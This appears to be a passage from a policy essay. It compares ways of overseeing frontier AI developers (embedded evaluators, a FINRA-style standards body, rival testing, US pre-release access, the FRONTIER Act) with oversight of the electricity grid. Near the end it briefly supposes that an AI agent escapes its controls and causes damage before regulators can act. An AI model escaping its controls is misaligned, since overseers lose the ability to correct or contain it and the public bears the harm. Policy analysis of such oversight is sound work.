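Embedded evaluators may also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, or avoid conflict for fear of losing access. American nuclear plants also have permanent government inspectors, but the plant's owner can't remove them. Anthropic's evaluators have access because Anthropic chose to give it. An embedded evaluator's position is therefore closer to that of the compliance officer inside a European grid company, but weaker, because the company can't dismiss that officer without the regulator's approval.

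*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. But Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown than companies trying to catch up. This is a good reason for a regulator, not the developer, to write the terms for outside evaluators, though not a reason to reject them. In a second essay, Amodei accepts that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

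### A standards body, or tests by rivals

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public must join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals.

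A similar AI body could pay specialists more than the government does and update its tests faster than Congress can pass laws. It would also set common standards for all developers, which the Frontier Model Forum says the field lacks. The comparison holds only if membership is compulsory, because a broker that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business, while an AI developer that left a voluntary body could carry on as before.

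An AI standards body would be harder to keep independent because there are so few AI developers. Because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of them are essential to its budget. If five AI companies paid for a standards body in proportion to their size, one might provide a third or more of its income. A levy set by law would help, and so would a board without a developer majority. The electricity industry still votes on NERC's draft standards, which is a similar weakness.

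Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and computing power, and they would be motivated to find flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2025, when they tested each other's publicly available models with some safeguards relaxed and both published their results.

Letting a rival test an unreleased model is a bigger step. The rival could learn about the model's strengths early, use its outputs to improve a competing model, or exaggerate a danger to delay the release. Two companies that expected to test each other repeatedly might also tacitly agree to be lenient. In the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI have each cut off or threatened to cut off a Musk company's access to models that were already on sale, so they are unlikely to volunteer their unreleased ones. Rivals could still contribute useful test questions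 and methods if a neutral organisation ran the tests.

### Government access before release

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

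The government can delay a release, but companies and the public do not know what a model has to do to pass. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Keeping some test questions secret may be reasonable, since publishing them could help attackers or let companies train for the test. Secrecy about the standards and procedures is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials delayed a model for safety reasons or political ones.

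The FRONTIER Act would partly change this. According to Rep. Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Officials would have to give written reasons for each order, and the order could be challenged in court. The government might still use export controls on other grounds, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military.

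Making the test compulsory would not be enough on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed CAISI would provide almost no check. The Institute also questions whether to build a private assessment industry from scratch for roughly five frontier developers, when a government team might be faster and more independent.

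A government evaluation team looks feasible. If five companies each released four major models a year and each evaluation occupied a team for six weeks, the work would take 120 team-weeks, or about three teams working all year. The agency would need more teams if several companies released models in the same month, and recruiting would still be difficult at government salaries. Auditing everything the companies do would be a much larger task, and private auditors would be most useful there.

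### Comparison with the grid

| Arrangement | Closest body on the grid | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | NERC before its standards became mandatory | Describes practices and does not set standards |
| METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes | Market monitor | No guaranteed access to data |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Compliance officer in a grid company | No legal protection against removal |
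| Rivals testing each other | NERC before its standards became mandatory | Testers would gain from a rival's delay |
| FINRA-style body with compulsory membership | NERC today | Far fewer members to share the cost |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | NERC's auditors today | The company chooses its verifier |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | System operator's power to disconnect | Limited to imminent catastrophes |
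| US access before release | No close match | Formally voluntary, with largely secret procedures |

The voluntary arrangements have worse prospects than the early NERC did, because AI developers compete much harder than utilities did then. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers within weeks. The risk from an unsafe model also falls largely on people outside the company, just as one utility's mistake can black out its neighbours.

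Unlike any of these bodies, a system operator is involved before anything goes wrong. It works from live data and can give binding orders without first proving that anyone broke a rule. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would supply some of that authority, but a verifier could take up to three days to refer a problem, and the Secretary would then have to make at least a preliminary determination. An AI agent that escaped its controls could do a lot of damage in that time.

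The automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend would also give evaluators a steady flow of current information. For example, an evaluator could receive an alert whenever a company switched off a safeguard or gave an internal agent new permissions. But an evaluator that could only mention the change in its next report would have little more influence than the Texas market monitor had in 2021.
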